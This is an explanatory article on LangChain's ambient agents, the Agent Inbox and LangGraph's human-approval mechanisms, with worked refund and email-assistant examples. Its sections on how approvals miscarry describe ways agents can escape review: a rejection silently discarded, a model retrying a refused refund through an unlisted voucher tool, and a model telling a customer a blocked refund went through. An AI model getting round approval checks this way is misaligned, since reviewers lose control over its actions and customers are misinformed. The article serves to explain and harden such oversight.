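# LangChain's ambient agents and the Agent Inbox

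## What ambient agents are and why LangChain proposed them

An ambient agent is an AI program that works in the background and starts when something happens, such as an email arriving, without a person typing a request. LangChain, a San Francisco company that makes tools for building AI agents, has promoted the idea under this name since August 2024. The company grew out of an open-source project started in 2022. *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) reported that it raised money at a valuation of $3 billion in November 2026. By the company's count, more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, its platform for running, testing and governing agents. LangChain's revenue comes from LangSmith, according to *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026); the underlying frameworks are open source.

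An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses which actions to take, and in what order, to finish a task. The model only produces text, so to send an email it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments (in this case the recipient, subject and body). Ordinary code then runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next action. The program can also stop before running the function and ask a person.

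LangGraph is LangChain's framework for agents that run for a long time. A developer defines the agent as a graph in which nodes are steps, edges determine which step can follow which, and all steps share one state. According to LangChain's documentation, the same graph can combine fixed code with model decisions. After each step, LangGraph can save a copy of the state, called a checkpoint. In LangChain's example, a run through two steps leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one holding the user's input, and one after each step. Checkpoints allow a run to stop for a minute or a day and then resume, or to go back to an earlier point.

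### From chat to event streams

The idea of ambient agents grew out of the limits of chat. In *UX for Agents, Part 1*, Harrison Chase (2024), LangChain's co-founder and chief executive, noted that language models often make mistakes and that chat gives users a natural way to correct them. But a person has to start every exchange, and on longer tasks the user is left watching the agent work. A week later, on 2 August 2024, *UX for Agents, Part 2* (Chase, 2024) proposed moving the work into the background. Users tolerate longer waits for background work, so an agent can do more and do it more carefully, and several agents can handle several tasks at once.

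The launch followed on 14 January 2025, with an email assistant as a working example. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) set the conditions that human messages should not be the only way to start an agent and that the design should let several agents run at once. On that basis, Chase defined ambient agents as agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", possibly on several events at a time. An event stream is a continuing series of events that a program watches, such as emails arriving in a mailbox.

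Chase noted that many ambient agents run on a schedule and check whether anything new has come in, rather than listening continuously. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide to much the same design under another name, describes an agent that spends most of its time asleep, wakes for an event, does its work, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. The guide says event sources should write to a stored list instead of calling the agent directly, because with direct calls two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

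Chase contrasted ambient agents with chat at AI Ascent, a conference held by Sequoia Capital, an investor in LangChain. The rows of this comparison come from the transcript, which Sequoia published in May 2025 as *Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox*.

| | Chat agent | Ambient agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A person's message | An event in the background |
| How many run at once | Usually one, perhaps a few in separate windows | As many as there are events, potentially thousands |
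| Tolerated delay | Short, because someone is waiting | Long, because nobody is waiting |
| Work that fits the delay | One or two tool calls | Many tool calls, with added steps for planning and reflection |
| Interface | A chat window | Not settled; the agent may be running without the user's knowledge |

Whether an agent counts as ambient depends on the first row, the trigger. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, available as AI Engineer's *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents* (2025), Chase declined to call the coding agent Claude Code or "deep research" tools, which spend a long time on a report, ambient because a human still starts them. He said the chat-and-ambient table was probably missing a middle column for agents that begin with a conversation and then continue alone. Earlier in the same talk, however, he had called coding agents that run for hours "ambient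 agents", so he did not use the term consistently. The trigger also affects who controls the agent, since a chat user decides when and how often it runs, while anyone who knows an email agent's address can start a run.

Like LangChain, the research paper *Proactive Agent* (October 2024) argued for agents that act unprompted, rather than "reactive" agents that wait for a user's instructions. Such agents have proved hard to build. *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark in which a model must keep a user's timetable up to date from ongoing chats, found that noise and concurrent conversations substantially challenge current models, and both are common in live event streams. Anthropic nonetheless reports a "resurgence" of such agents in 2026, which it attributes to models that are cheaper and better at judging when to check in with the user. The meaning of "ambient agents" has also shifted. Salesforce's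 *Ambient Agents* (2026) uses the term for software that offers insights to staff during live customer calls, which is quite different from an agent working through a mailbox unattended.

### Notify, question and review

Chase stressed from the start that ambient does not mean fully autonomous. The launch post describes three situations in which an agent should contact a person, each with an example from Chase's own email.

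*Notify* is for events that the user should see but the agent cannot handle. For example, the agent cannot sign a document when Docusign requests an electronic signature, but Chase needs to know about the request. *Question* is for missing information. If someone invites Chase to a conference and the agent's instructions don't cover conferences, the agent should ask whether he wants to go, as a human assistant would, rather than guess. *Review* is for actions that could do damage. For example, the agent drafts an outgoing email, and Chase approves it, edits the text or tells the agent what to change.

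These occasions have different triggers, which matters more than the launch post suggests. A developer can hard-code a review so that every call to the email-sending function stops for approval, regardless of how the model assesses the message. But a question reaches the user only if the model detects that it lacks information. If the model fills the gap with a plausible guess instead, the user learns of the guess only if it later appears in a draft. The problem is worse for notices, because when the model wrongly ignores an important message, there may be no draft to inspect.

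By the time of the AI Ascent talk, Chase's example of human review was an agent that gives refunds to customers who email in. He said a company would want a human to approve some of the refunds, "definitely when it starts". That wording allows for the company to drop the approvals later, once it trusts the agent.

### In the loop and on the loop

Notify, question and review are all forms of human-in-the-loop design, in which the agent involves a person at certain points. The August 2024 post gave at least as much attention to human-on-the-loop design, in which the agent keeps working while a person can watch its steps, pause it, or go back and correct it. Chase's example was Devin, an AI software engineer that runs for long stretches and lets its user see every step, rewind the project to an earlier state and give corrections from there.

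Suppose that an agent has gone wrong on step 4 of 10 by calling a tool with the wrong argument. Chase lists three ways to put it right:

1. The person types out the correct tool call and substitutes it for the faulty one. The run resumes as if the model had produced the right call itself, so the record the model works from shows no mistake.
2. The person tells the agent how to improve the call ("call it with argument X, not argument Y") and the model tries again. Here the model has its poor attempt in front of it, along with the correction.
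3. The person changes the agent's instructions or state as they stood at step 4 and reruns from that point. The model never sees the bad call and simply follows the new instructions.

Replacing the call gives the most certainty about that step, but the person has to know exactly what a correct call looks like. Rewriting the instructions can remove the cause of the error, but it requires a new run, and the later steps may come out differently.

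Chase later called this kind of correction "time travel", with the example of returning to step 10 of 100. Going back to a checkpoint restores only the agent's saved state and doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. *Use time-travel*, in LangChain's current documentation, states that steps before the chosen checkpoint do not run again, but all later steps do, including their requests to outside services. Changing the state at an old checkpoint creates a new branch and leaves the original history intact. If the agent sent an email at step 6, correcting step 4 afterwards does not unsend it, and the rerun may well send a second one. Approval points fire again on a rerun, so an email that needs approval would come back to the user for another decision, while one that doesn't would be sent automatically.

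This limit is easy to miss in software development, because a programmer can undo a mistake by returning to the previous saved version of the code. Chase gave this ability to revert as one reason coding was among the first areas where agents caught on. Sent emails and refunds can't be undone this way, so control there has to come mainly from approval beforehand. Human-on-the-loop control also depends on someone watching. If the agent makes a mistake at step 4, it does not stop by itself, and a person has to notice the mistake, ideally before step 6.

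### The benefits claimed for human involvement

In the launch post, Chase says that keeping a human in the loop lowers the stakes, builds trust and lets the agent learn.

The argument about stakes is that people would need to trust an agent immensely to let it update a database or write to an important client unsupervised, but much less if they had to approve those actions first. An approval step ensures that someone approves each email before it goes out, but that person can miss errors, so Chase overstated the protection when he wrote that "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". For example, a reviewer who is checking the tone may not notice that a well-written draft to the right client cites the wrong contract. The approval step also doesn't help with emails that should have been sent but weren't.

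The World's Fair talk offers a way to make this more exact. An agent is worth putting into production, Chase proposed, when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that it succeeds, *V* the value of a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *C* the cost of running it. Human approval is meant to shrink the loss. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the bad outputs, the loss term becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*, and the reviewer's time joins the costs on the right. Take 1,000 drafts of which 50 are bad (the figures are invented). A reviewer who catches nine in ten lets 5 through, and one who catches half lets 25 through. The launch claim amounts to setting *c* at 1.

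It also leaves out the reviewer's time. Ambient agents are appealing because hundreds or thousands can run at once, but if each of them stops for approval, the work of approving grows with the number of events. There is little reason to expect *c* to hold steady as the queue lengthens (a later section takes up the evidence on how people review). Chase recognized part of this problem when he answered a question after the World's Fair talk. He said that putting a human into every step provides no value because each step is so small, and that he preferred to have the agent do a great deal of work and then present a first draft. This reduces interruptions, but each decision then covers more work, with more places for errors.

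LangChain reasons that because colleagues ask one another questions and run ideas past each other, users will trust and adopt an agent that communicates in the same way. That may be true, but a familiar way of communicating can raise people's trust in an agent without making it more accurate. At the World's Fair, Chase was fairly open that perception was much of the point. He called fears about agents running wild "outsized" and said a human approver changes "the cost calculations in people's minds". He described a customer who showed a company review panel the LangSmith record of an agent's steps, after which the meeting finished early. This anecdote is about getting an agent approved and doesn't establish whether the panel was right.

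The learning argument is the soundest of the three. An agent needs feedback to adapt to its user, and the user's edits and answers provide it in the ordinary course of work. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, an interview recorded about a year after the launch, Chase described moving his email agent to a newer LangChain product with the same starting prompt and tools but without its accumulated memory. He found it noticeably worse and had still not fully switched over. But an agent that treats approved drafts as good ones can also learn mistakes that the reviewer missed.

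Chase offered all of this as a design argument, and he heads a company that sells the tools. The launch post also explains that LangGraph suits ambient agents because it saves state, can pause to consult a person and has long-term memory, and because its hosted platform can run scheduled jobs. The post doesn't compare error rates with and without review or report how often Chase corrected a draft. His reasoning may still be right, but these posts and talks don't show how much safer an approval step makes an agent.

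### From Slack to an inbox

Chase's assistant first reached him through Slack, the workplace messaging service, where it sent questions and he answered in threads. Slack was appealing because everyone at LangChain already used it throughout the working day. But notifications were easy to lose track of, and a few unanswered ones soon became a backlog in a channel that was hard to navigate. Slack also made it awkward to do anything in reply except send the agent a message.

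The replacement was the Agent Inbox, which LangChain modelled partly on an email inbox and partly on a customer-support ticketing system. It lists every open exchange between the user and an agent, so a request stays visible until somebody deals with it. Because it is a separate interface, it also has room for buttons and panels that a chat thread lacks. At launch it sorted items only by time, served a single user, and did not yet have priorities or shared queues.

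Chase had been using the name "agent inbox" since the previous summer, with some unease. In August 2024 he remarked that it was more accurately an inbox for humans to assist agents, "a bit of a chilling thought". His description is accurate because the agents fill the list and a person works through it, although the name suggests that agents receive the work.

The first version left out too much of chat. Users would answer a request and then wait for the agent to send another, which was tiresome when the answers were only a few words long. LangChain changed the inbox so that opening it puts the user in a live chat with the agent. In the later Sequoia interview, Chase called this "a big unlock" and said he did not think a purely asynchronous mode really worked yet.

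## How the Agent Inbox pauses an agent and returns a person's decision

The Agent Inbox depends on a LangGraph function called `interrupt`, which pauses an agent in the middle of a task and later gives it a person's answer. LangChain's post introducing the function, *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt*, compares it to Python's standard `input` command, which shows a question in a terminal and waits for someone to type. `input` ties up the program while it waits, so it can't be used on a server handling many events. An interrupted LangGraph agent takes up only storage space, and a person can resume it months later on a different machine.

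### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer-service agent reads complaints as they arrive. A customer writes that a $120 kettle came broken, and the model decides to refund it.

1. The model writes a tool call for a function named `issue_refund`, with the order number and the amount as arguments.
2. The node that handles refunds puts this call into a request and passes it to `interrupt`. The function raises an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors, and the node stops at that line.
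3. LangGraph catches the exception and saves the agent's state under a thread ID, which is a label for this run's saved history. It marks the thread as interrupted and stores the request with it.
4. The Agent Inbox, which has the web address of the company's LangGraph server, fetches the request and shows it in the reviewer's list.
5. The reviewer reads the request and accepts it. The inbox sends the answer to the server for the same thread.
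6. LangGraph loads the saved state and starts the refund node again from its first line. When the node reaches `interrupt` this time, the function returns the reviewer's answer instead of stopping. The node issues the refund and the agent carries on.

The requests stay on the server, so their safety depends on its storage. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the guide to the function, tells developers to keep checkpoints in a database in production. The guide's sample code mostly keeps them in memory, where a restart would erase every pending request.

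The wait has no time limit. If the reviewer forgets about the kettle, the agent never issues the refund. That is the safer default for a payment, but the customer doesn't get the money. A company that wants reminders or a deadline has to build them.

### What the inbox shows and what it sends back

The inbox can only display requests in a format it recognises. LangChain's *Agent Inbox* (2024), the project's public code repository, defines that format, and the kettle request would look like this:

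```python
{
    "action_request": {
        "action": "issue_refund",
        "args": {"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 120},
    },
    "config": {
        "allow_accept": True,
        "allow_edit": True,
        "allow_respond": True,
        "allow_ignore": True,
    },
    "description": "Customer reports a broken kettle. Photo attached.",
}
```

The reviewer sees the action name as a heading, with the arguments below it. The developer can give background or instructions in the description, which is free text. The four flags control which responses the inbox offers.

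| Response | What the agent's code receives | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The proposed action and arguments, converted to text | Refund $120 on order A-1047 |
| Edit | The action with the reviewer's changes, also as text | Refund $60 on order A-1047 |
| Response | One piece of text | "Ask for the serial number first" |
| Ignore | No content, only the fact that the reviewer chose to ignore | Nothing further |

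The conversion to text is easy to miss. The number 120 comes back as the text "120", and the developer's code has to convert it back to a number before making a payment.

Different combinations of flags produce the notices, questions and reviews that Chase described at the launch. With only "ignore" switched on, the request is a notification the user can dismiss. Adding "response" makes it a question the user can answer or skip. A review of a refund or an outgoing email would normally have all four flags on. LangChain doesn't prescribe these settings. The sample in the repository allows only "ignore" and "response", which would suit either a question or a notice that invites a reply, so the user has to be able to tell which it is from the heading and description.

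The inbox only returns which of the four responses the person chose, and the developer's code has to carry it out. Suppose a developer writes a rule to pay a refund unless the reviewer picks "ignore". A reviewer who types "No, we already refunded this" has picked "response", so the code pays the refund anyway. The format doesn't prevent this, because "response" covers answers, comments and objections.

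The answer contains only the response type and its content, with no field for the responder's name. The inbox connects to the server with a key that the user enters and the browser stores. A company that needs to know who approved a refund therefore has to record that separately.

### Why a refund can go out twice

Step 6 of the refund example contains the main technical hazard. LangGraph does not resume at the line where it stopped. It reruns the whole node, including everything before the pause. (Earlier nodes do not run again.)

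Suppose that the developer considers a $120 refund routine and wants a person to check only the email that goes with it:

```python
# Faulty: the refund comes before the pause
def refund_node(state):
    issue_refund(state["order_id"], 120)
    answer = interrupt("Send this email to the customer?")
    if answer == "yes":
        send_email(state["draft"])
```

The node's first run refunds $120 and pauses. When the reviewer answers, LangGraph restarts the node from the top, which refunds another $120 before the node receives the answer. This happens whether the reviewer said yes or no. A second question in the same node would cause a third refund, because a node that pauses *n* times runs the code before its first pause *n* + 1 times.

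Asking first solves the problem:

```python
# Corrected: the pause comes before the refund
def refund_node(state):
    answer = interrupt("Refund $120 and send this email?")
    if answer == "yes":
        issue_refund(state["order_id"], 120)
        send_email(state["draft"])
```

If the refund should go ahead without approval, the developer can put it in a separate, earlier node. LangChain also recommends making any action before a pause idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. A payment system could do this by rejecting a second refund with the same reference number.

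This behaviour surprises people who build with the framework. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, Anthony described duplicate log entries after every resume and asked whether a node could detect that it was resuming. Another forum member, keenborder786, replied that LangGraph has no supported way to do that and that rerunning is "the contract". The suggested remedies were to split the node or to store a marker in the state recording that the work was done. Splitting looks safer, because a node normally updates the state when it finishes, so a marker that it sets just before pausing may be missing on the second run.

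Rerunning a node can also produce a draft that differs from the one the reviewer approved. If a node calls the model for a draft and then pauses, it calls the model again when it resumes and may get different wording. Code that sends the new draft would send an email that nobody has read. A developer can avoid this by drafting in an earlier node or by sending the text returned with the reviewer's answer. The second option is a good reason for the inbox to return the full arguments on "accept" instead of only the approval.

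The way the pause works creates two more hazards. Programmers routinely add general-purpose error handlers to keep software from crashing. Because `interrupt` stops a node by raising an exception, such a handler around it will catch that exception, and the agent will continue without pausing. The second hazard arises when a node asks several questions, because LangGraph matches answers to questions only by position. If the node asks about a refund and then a store credit, but skips the refund question on the rerun, LangGraph applies the "yes" meant for the refund to the credit.

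Even with the right order, the facts may have changed during the wait. A reviewer might approve the kettle refund on Monday after a colleague refunded it by phone on Friday. The approval applies to the situation the reviewer saw, and LangGraph can't detect whether it has changed. In the November 2026 version of its guide, LangChain tells developers to reread outside facts such as prices, stock and policy after a long pause, before the agent acts. For the kettle, the code should check the order's refund history after the answer arrives and ask again if anything relevant has changed.

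The guide also warns that a node can fail after paying the refund but before finishing, and a retry may then pay it again. So the payment system needs its own protection against duplicates even if the agent's code is in the right order.

If a company already approves refunds in a finance system, the guide recommends submitting the refund there in one node, saving its reference number, and pausing in a separate node. When someone resumes the agent, it should look up the decision in the finance system and treat the resume message only as a sign that the person has come back. If the amount changes, the agent should submit a new request so nobody can alter an approved refund through the agent.

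### The newer approval middleware

Developers who use `interrupt` alone have to write the code that turns a person's answer into an action. LangChain now supplies much of that code as middleware, which sits between the model's tool calls and the functions that carry them out. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, as of November 2026, describes four decisions a person can make.

| Decision | Does the tool run? | What the model receives |
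|---|---|---|
| Approve | Yes, as the model proposed | The tool's result |
| Edit | Yes, with the reviewer's arguments | The tool's result, after a note that a person replaced the call |
| Reject | No | An error, with the reviewer's reason |
| Respond | No | The reviewer's message, as a successful result |

The middleware developed from the inbox's format. In the notes to an early version, LangChain planned to rename "accept" as "approve" and "respond" as "reject". The current version has both "reject" and "respond", so an objection no longer counts as an answer. "Respond" is now for tools whose whole purpose is to ask a person something, such as which colour a customer wants.

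A developer lists the tools that need approval and the decisions allowed for each. In LangChain's example, the agent pauses before writing a file, where the person has all four options, and before running a database command, where the person can only approve or reject. It reads data without pausing. Tools that aren't on the list run without approval, so if someone later gives the refund agent a `send_voucher` tool and forgets to list it, the agent can send vouchers without asking.

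The developer can also add a rule that pauses only some calls to a tool, such as refunds above $100. This reduces the reviewer's work, but the reviewer never sees the calls that a weak rule lets through. One of LangChain's examples pauses file writes unless the path begins with `/workspace/`, so it would allow `/workspace/../settings`, which leads out of the folder. Another allows any database command that starts with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading. If the database accepts several commands at once, a deletion could follow a harmless read. These are short teaching examples, but developers copy such examples.

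When the model proposes several actions at once, the middleware can pause in two ways. In batched mode, the default, it puts all the calls that need review into one request, and the reviewer must return decisions in the same order. In per-call mode, each call has its own pause and ID, so the agent can issue an approved $120 refund while a $1,200 refund is still waiting. In batched mode, both refunds would wait until the reviewer had decided on each. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

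### How a decision can miscarry

The worst failure described in LangChain's documentation is that a reviewer's rejection can have no effect. The middleware checks the developer's rule once when the model proposes a call and again when the agent resumes. If the call doesn't need approval under the rule at the second check, the tool runs and the middleware discards the reviewer's answer, "even a `reject`". For example, a rule might pause refunds only outside office hours. The agent proposes the $120 refund at 11 p.m., and a reviewer rejects it at 9.30 the next morning. The rule no longer requires a pause, so the customer gets the money. A rule is safe only if it gives the same result for the same call every time, which excludes any rule that depends on the clock, a running total or a customer record that may change.

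"Respond" can mislead the agent in a different way. If a reviewer uses it to write "This customer isn't eligible", the refund stops, but the model receives the message as the result of a successful refund call and might tell the customer that the refund is on its way. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, but the simplest setting for a tool allows all four decisions, including this one, so the developer should switch it off for refunds. In the JavaScript version, LangChain labels messages that a person wrote in place of a tool, so that an interface can distinguish them from real results.

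Per-call mode can still cause a double refund, for a different reason. Suppose a reviewer answers three requests together and one answer is invalid, perhaps because an edit left out the amount. The tools for the two valid answers can run while the inbox still lists those requests as pending. If the reviewer answers them again, the tools run twice. LangChain advises checking all the answers first or sending them one at a time.

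The danger in batched mode is that a decision is applied to the wrong request. If an interface returns "approve, reject" in the wrong order, the agent may pay the $1,200 refund and refuse the $120 one. In *HITL*, another forum question, elozano98 found that rejecting one action rejected the whole batch. Someone who replied confirmed this for the JavaScript version and said that the Python version handled each action separately. Rejecting the whole batch blocks legitimate refunds but doesn't pay any that the reviewer refused.

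An edit can lead the model to call the tool again, because its record still contains the original call. If a reviewer cuts the refund from $120 to $60, the model may treat the lower amount as an error and try to refund the rest. By default, per-call mode therefore adds a note, which developers can remove, saying that a person replaced the call on purpose and that the model should not repeat the original. Even with the note, LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, since large ones can lead the model to change its approach and call the tool again.

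A rejection is similarly limited because it blocks only one call, though it includes an instruction to the model not to try again. The model may still propose the same refund later, which sends the reviewer another request, or it may try another way to compensate the customer. If it uses the unlisted voucher tool, nobody gets a request.

LangChain published these warnings itself but gave no figures on how often each failure happens. Careful code can prevent most of the failures, but the reviewer usually can't see whether the developer wrote it. A rejection that worked looks the same on the screen as one the middleware discarded.

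### What the code enforces and what the developer chooses

A gated call, meaning one that has reached a working pause, is guaranteed to wait for an answer. This holds even if a customer's email contains text designed to manipulate the model, as long as the developer's rule catches the resulting call.

The developer decides which tools and amounts require approval and what the reviewer sees. The kettle request above shows the order number, the amount and a one-line description, but not whether the customer has claimed for other kettles this year. If the model writes the description, the reviewer is judging the model's proposal by the model's own account of it, so it would be better to have ordinary code pull the refund history from the company's records. LangChain recommends a detailed description but doesn't specify what it should contain.

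### Whether LangChain still maintains the open-source inbox

LangChain opened the inbox's repository in November 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. In March 2026, LangChain's GitHub page still showed it as public, with 11 open issues and 21 proposed code changes awaiting a decision. It was last updated on 21 March, which suggests it had not been abandoned, though the update may have been trivial. The same page listed an email assistant and a social media agent among LangChain's open-source apps, but not the inbox.

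LangChain's *HumanInterrupt*, a reference page for developers, marks the original code location of the Agent Inbox's request format as deprecated and gives a new one. LangChain's *langgraph-prebuilt 1.1.3*, a package description from 2026, still presents the format as the way to use the inbox. But the newer middleware structures its requests differently, so a developer can't assume that the inbox will display them and may need to convert them or build another screen.

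The repository also links to a hosted copy for people who don't want to run the inbox themselves. The link appeared in the project's instructions in May 2025, and the service may no longer work, so it is worth testing before relying on it for approvals. Another option is the separate inbox in LangSmith Fleet, LangChain's commercial product for managing agents.

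## The email assistant and the course built around it

LangChain released two email assistants in 2025. The first, Harrison Chase's own, came out in January with the announcement of ambient agents. The second is a simpler version for teaching, and its code shows in detail what a reviewer can and can't control.

Chase had been using his email assistant for about six months by then. LangChain offered it as a free hosted service and as open-source code for developers to learn from.

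The teaching version is in a public code repository called agents-from-scratch. LangChain taught it at a workshop in May 2025, during its first conference, and released a course based on it in June. The course builds the agent first, then adds tests, human review and memory. The tools in these stages are placeholders, so "sending" an email only returns a confirmation message. A final version connects to Gmail. The assistant's user is Lance, a software engineer at LangChain.

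LangChain still listed the course in May 2026. That month, SourcePulse's *agents-from-scratch*, a profile of the repository, showed 1,785 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). The free hosted version of Chase's assistant may no longer run. LangChain has also published templates for people who don't write code. Its *Email Assistant* sends replies and schedules meetings with the user's approval. Its *Executive Assistant*, a template for LangSmith Fleet, adds a morning brief and reminders for deadlines buried in emails, and it "silently handles noise".

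### How the teaching version handles an email

The first step is triage. A model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the 2025 code) reads the email and a set of written rules about what matters to Lance, then outputs its reasoning and one of three labels.

| Label | Examples from the default rules | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Marketing newsletters, spam, threads where Lance is only copied in | The run ends |
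| Notify | Subscription renewals, HR deadlines, GitHub notifications | The email appears in the Agent Inbox, where Lance can dismiss it or say how to reply |
| Respond | Direct questions, meeting requests, family and medical reminders | The agent starts work on a reply |

To work on a reply, the model calls one tool at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it calls a tool named `Done`. The assistant pauses for review before sending an email, scheduling a meeting or asking Lance a question, but not before checking the calendar.

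As in LangChain's middleware, the agent pauses for approval before calling a tool only if the tool's name is on a list. The Gmail tools have different names from the placeholders (`send_email_tool` instead of `write_email`, for example), so a developer who swaps them in must also update the list, or the agent will send real emails without asking.

Lance's answer determines the next step:

| Lance's response | To a draft email or meeting | To a question |
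|---|---|---|
| Accept | The tool runs as proposed | Not available |
| Edit | The tool runs with Lance's changes | Not available |
| Response | The tool doesn't run, and the model tries again with the feedback | The model continues with the answer |
| Ignore | The tool doesn't run, and the whole run ends | The whole run ends |

If Lance chooses "ignore" for a proposed meeting, the agent also abandons the reply, so the sender hears nothing. To decline politely, he has to choose "response" and tell the agent to write a refusal. If he accepts a meeting and then ignores the email that goes with it, the meeting stays in the calendar.

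In *LangChain Interrupt Conference*, notes and code from the workshop, Wu (2025) found all these cases "pretty complicated even just for a simple email assistant".

### A request for a 45-minute tax call

In one of the course's test emails, the sender asks Lance for a call of about 45 minutes to discuss tax planning and suggests Tuesday or Thursday afternoon of the following week. Suppose Lance is willing to talk for only 30 minutes.

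1. Triage labels the email "respond", because the rules put meeting requests in that group.
2. The model checks the calendar for Tuesday, without a pause. The placeholder calendar returns the same free times for every day: 9 a.m., 2 p.m. and 4 p.m.
3. The model proposes a meeting and the run pauses. The Agent Inbox shows Lance the original email and the proposal, which might look like this:

```python
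schedule_meeting(
    attendees=["Lance Martin", "Project Manager"],
    subject="Tax planning call",
    duration_minutes=45,   # Lance changes this to 30
    preferred_day="Tuesday's date",
    start_time=14,
)
```

4. Lance changes 45 to 30 and submits the edit. The code schedules the shorter meeting and rewrites the agent's history so that the model appears to have proposed 30 minutes itself.
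5. A separate call to a model updates Lance's stored calendar preferences.
6. The model drafts an email confirming the meeting. The run pauses again, and Lance reads the draft and accepts it.
7. The model calls `Done` and the run ends.

The meeting and the email reach Lance separately because the prompt includes an instruction to call one tool at a time, which the code doesn't enforce. If the model proposed both at once, a single node would schedule the meeting, pause for the email and schedule the meeting again when it restarted, just as the faulty refund node pays twice. Scheduling it twice does no harm with a placeholder calendar, but it would with a real one.

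### How an edit becomes a stored preference

The assistant stores Lance's preferences as plain text, with separate entries for triage, writing style and calendar, and adds them to the prompts for later emails. In the workshop code that Wu published, a function updates an entry by sending its current text to GPT-4.1 with a description of the feedback. The model returns a complete new text and a justification, and the function replaces the old text with the new one.

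The prompt for this step tells the model, in capitals, never to overwrite the whole profile. But the function replaces the whole profile with the model's output every time, so old preferences are kept only if the model copies them correctly. The function doesn't save earlier versions, and it doesn't save the justification, which would have helped Lance work out later why a preference was there.

*Building a Self‑Learning LangGraph Memory System with Feedback Loops and Dynamic Prompts*, published by Data STUDIO, describes a test of the same change. When the user accepted a 45-minute meeting, the stored preferences didn't change. When the user cut it to 30 minutes, the calendar preferences gained a rule like "prefer 30-minute meetings". The article is condensed from another tutorial, so it is weak evidence, but the result fits the workshop code. Because accepting a draft leaves the preferences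 unchanged, a bad draft that Lance approves by mistake doesn't become a preference.

The test shows less learning than it seems to. The repository's default calendar preferences already include a preference for 30-minute meetings. If the tested assistant started from that text, its prompt already contained the preference and the model still proposed 45 minutes, presumably because the sender had asked for that. Storing the preference again may not change the outcome next time. Data STUDIO states that later runs will apply the new rules but doesn't describe one.

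### What the course's tests measure

The course tests the assistant on 16 invented emails. The correct label is "respond" for eight of them, "notify" for six and "ignore" for two.

| Test | Emails | Condition for passing | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 16 | The label matches exactly | How serious a wrong label would be |
| Tool calls | 8 | Every expected tool appears | The arguments, the order and any extra calls |
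| Reply | 8 | A second model, GPT-4o, finds that the run meets every written criterion | Whether Lance would have sent it |

For the tax call, the assistant is expected to use the tools that check the calendar, schedule the meeting and write the email, along with `Done`. An assistant that scheduled the call for the wrong month would still pass the tool-call test. The reply test is stricter because the second model reads the whole run and must cite text for each criterion. One criterion is a 45-minute meeting, so an assistant that had learned Lance's preference for 30-minute meetings could fail. This doesn't happen in practice because each test starts with a fresh memory.

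The tests also accept every paused action automatically, and never edit a draft, reject one or answer a question. This is a reasonable way to measure the agent's own work, but it doesn't measure human review. One test email invites Lance to a conference, which was Chase's example at launch of when an agent should ask the user first. The course's test counts a reply expressing interest in attending as correct, and the agent can pass without asking Lance anything.

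The repository includes a prompt for judging whether updated preferences are "more accurate" than the old ones, but the standard test run doesn't use it. The judge would also have to guess from the feedback what Lance wants, just as the memory step does.

The course's text gives no scores. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about the most worrying error, ignoring an email that matters, because only 14 of the test emails can reveal it. If those 14 were a random sample of real mail, labelling them all correctly would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 19% (at 95% confidence).

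The test emails aren't a random sample, and the default rules fit them suspiciously well. The rules mention missing API endpoints, subscription renewals and Lance's daughter, and each of these has a matching test email. A high score would mostly show that the model can follow rules written for the mail it receives, while real mail includes senders and subjects that no rule covers.

Some of the correct answers are also debatable. One email warns that a subscription will renew automatically for $1,499. Its official label is "notify", but a comment in the same file marks it "ignore".

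### Mail that never reaches the reviewer

If triage labels that renewal email "ignore", the run ends and nothing appears in the Agent Inbox. Lance could review every request carefully and still pay $1,499 for a subscription he meant to cancel. The email stays in his mailbox, where he could find it, but the assistant is supposed to save him from looking.

Memory can make this worse. When triage flags an unimportant email, Lance dismisses it, and the assistant learns from that. According to *ai email assistant*, the description of a similar project by another developer, dismissing a notice makes the assistant less likely to mark such emails "respond" in future, and replying to one makes it more likely. But when triage ignores an important email, Lance has nothing to react to, so the assistant learns nothing. Once triage classifies a type of email as "ignore", the review process gives him no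 chance to correct it. This follows from the design, but neither the course nor the workshop code measures how often it happens.

Some emails don't reach triage. In the 2025 code for Gmail, a scheduled job runs every ten minutes by default and looks for unread mail from the past hour. If Lance opens an email on his phone and means to answer it later, the job skips it. LangChain also warns in its setup notes that Gmail's search can lag or leave out messages.

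M.G. Siegler, a technology columnist, has gone further in delegating this kind of sorting. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), he describes relying on assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to tell him which emails need an answer, and writes that anyone still waiting for a reply should blame his agent. He checked the inbox himself at first but became comfortable giving that up after a few months. He still rejects all the replies the assistants draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name, although drafts are much easier to review than the sorting he delegates.

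The column is partly a joke and doesn't mention any particular email that went missing. Siegler considers the agents very good at picking out what matters. But he developed at least some of his trust in them while he was still checking, and without checking he may not notice if they get worse.

Three safeguards that the course doesn't include could help with wrongly ignored email. The first is to show the user a random sample of ignored mail, which is better for measuring the problem than for rescuing a particular email. If 1% of ignored emails are mistakes, a check of 20 has only an 18% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires checking about 300. For one person, a daily list of ignored senders and subjects would probably work better, though Lance would have to skim it. Ordinary code could also send anything from chosen people, or anything that mentions a payment, straight to "notify",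 however the model classifies it.

### When a correction teaches the wrong lesson

The memory prompt includes an example in which the user complains that the assistant "shouldn't have responded to that system admin notification". In the updated profile, all system admin notifications move from "respond" to "notify", although the user complained about only one and didn't say what should happen to the rest.

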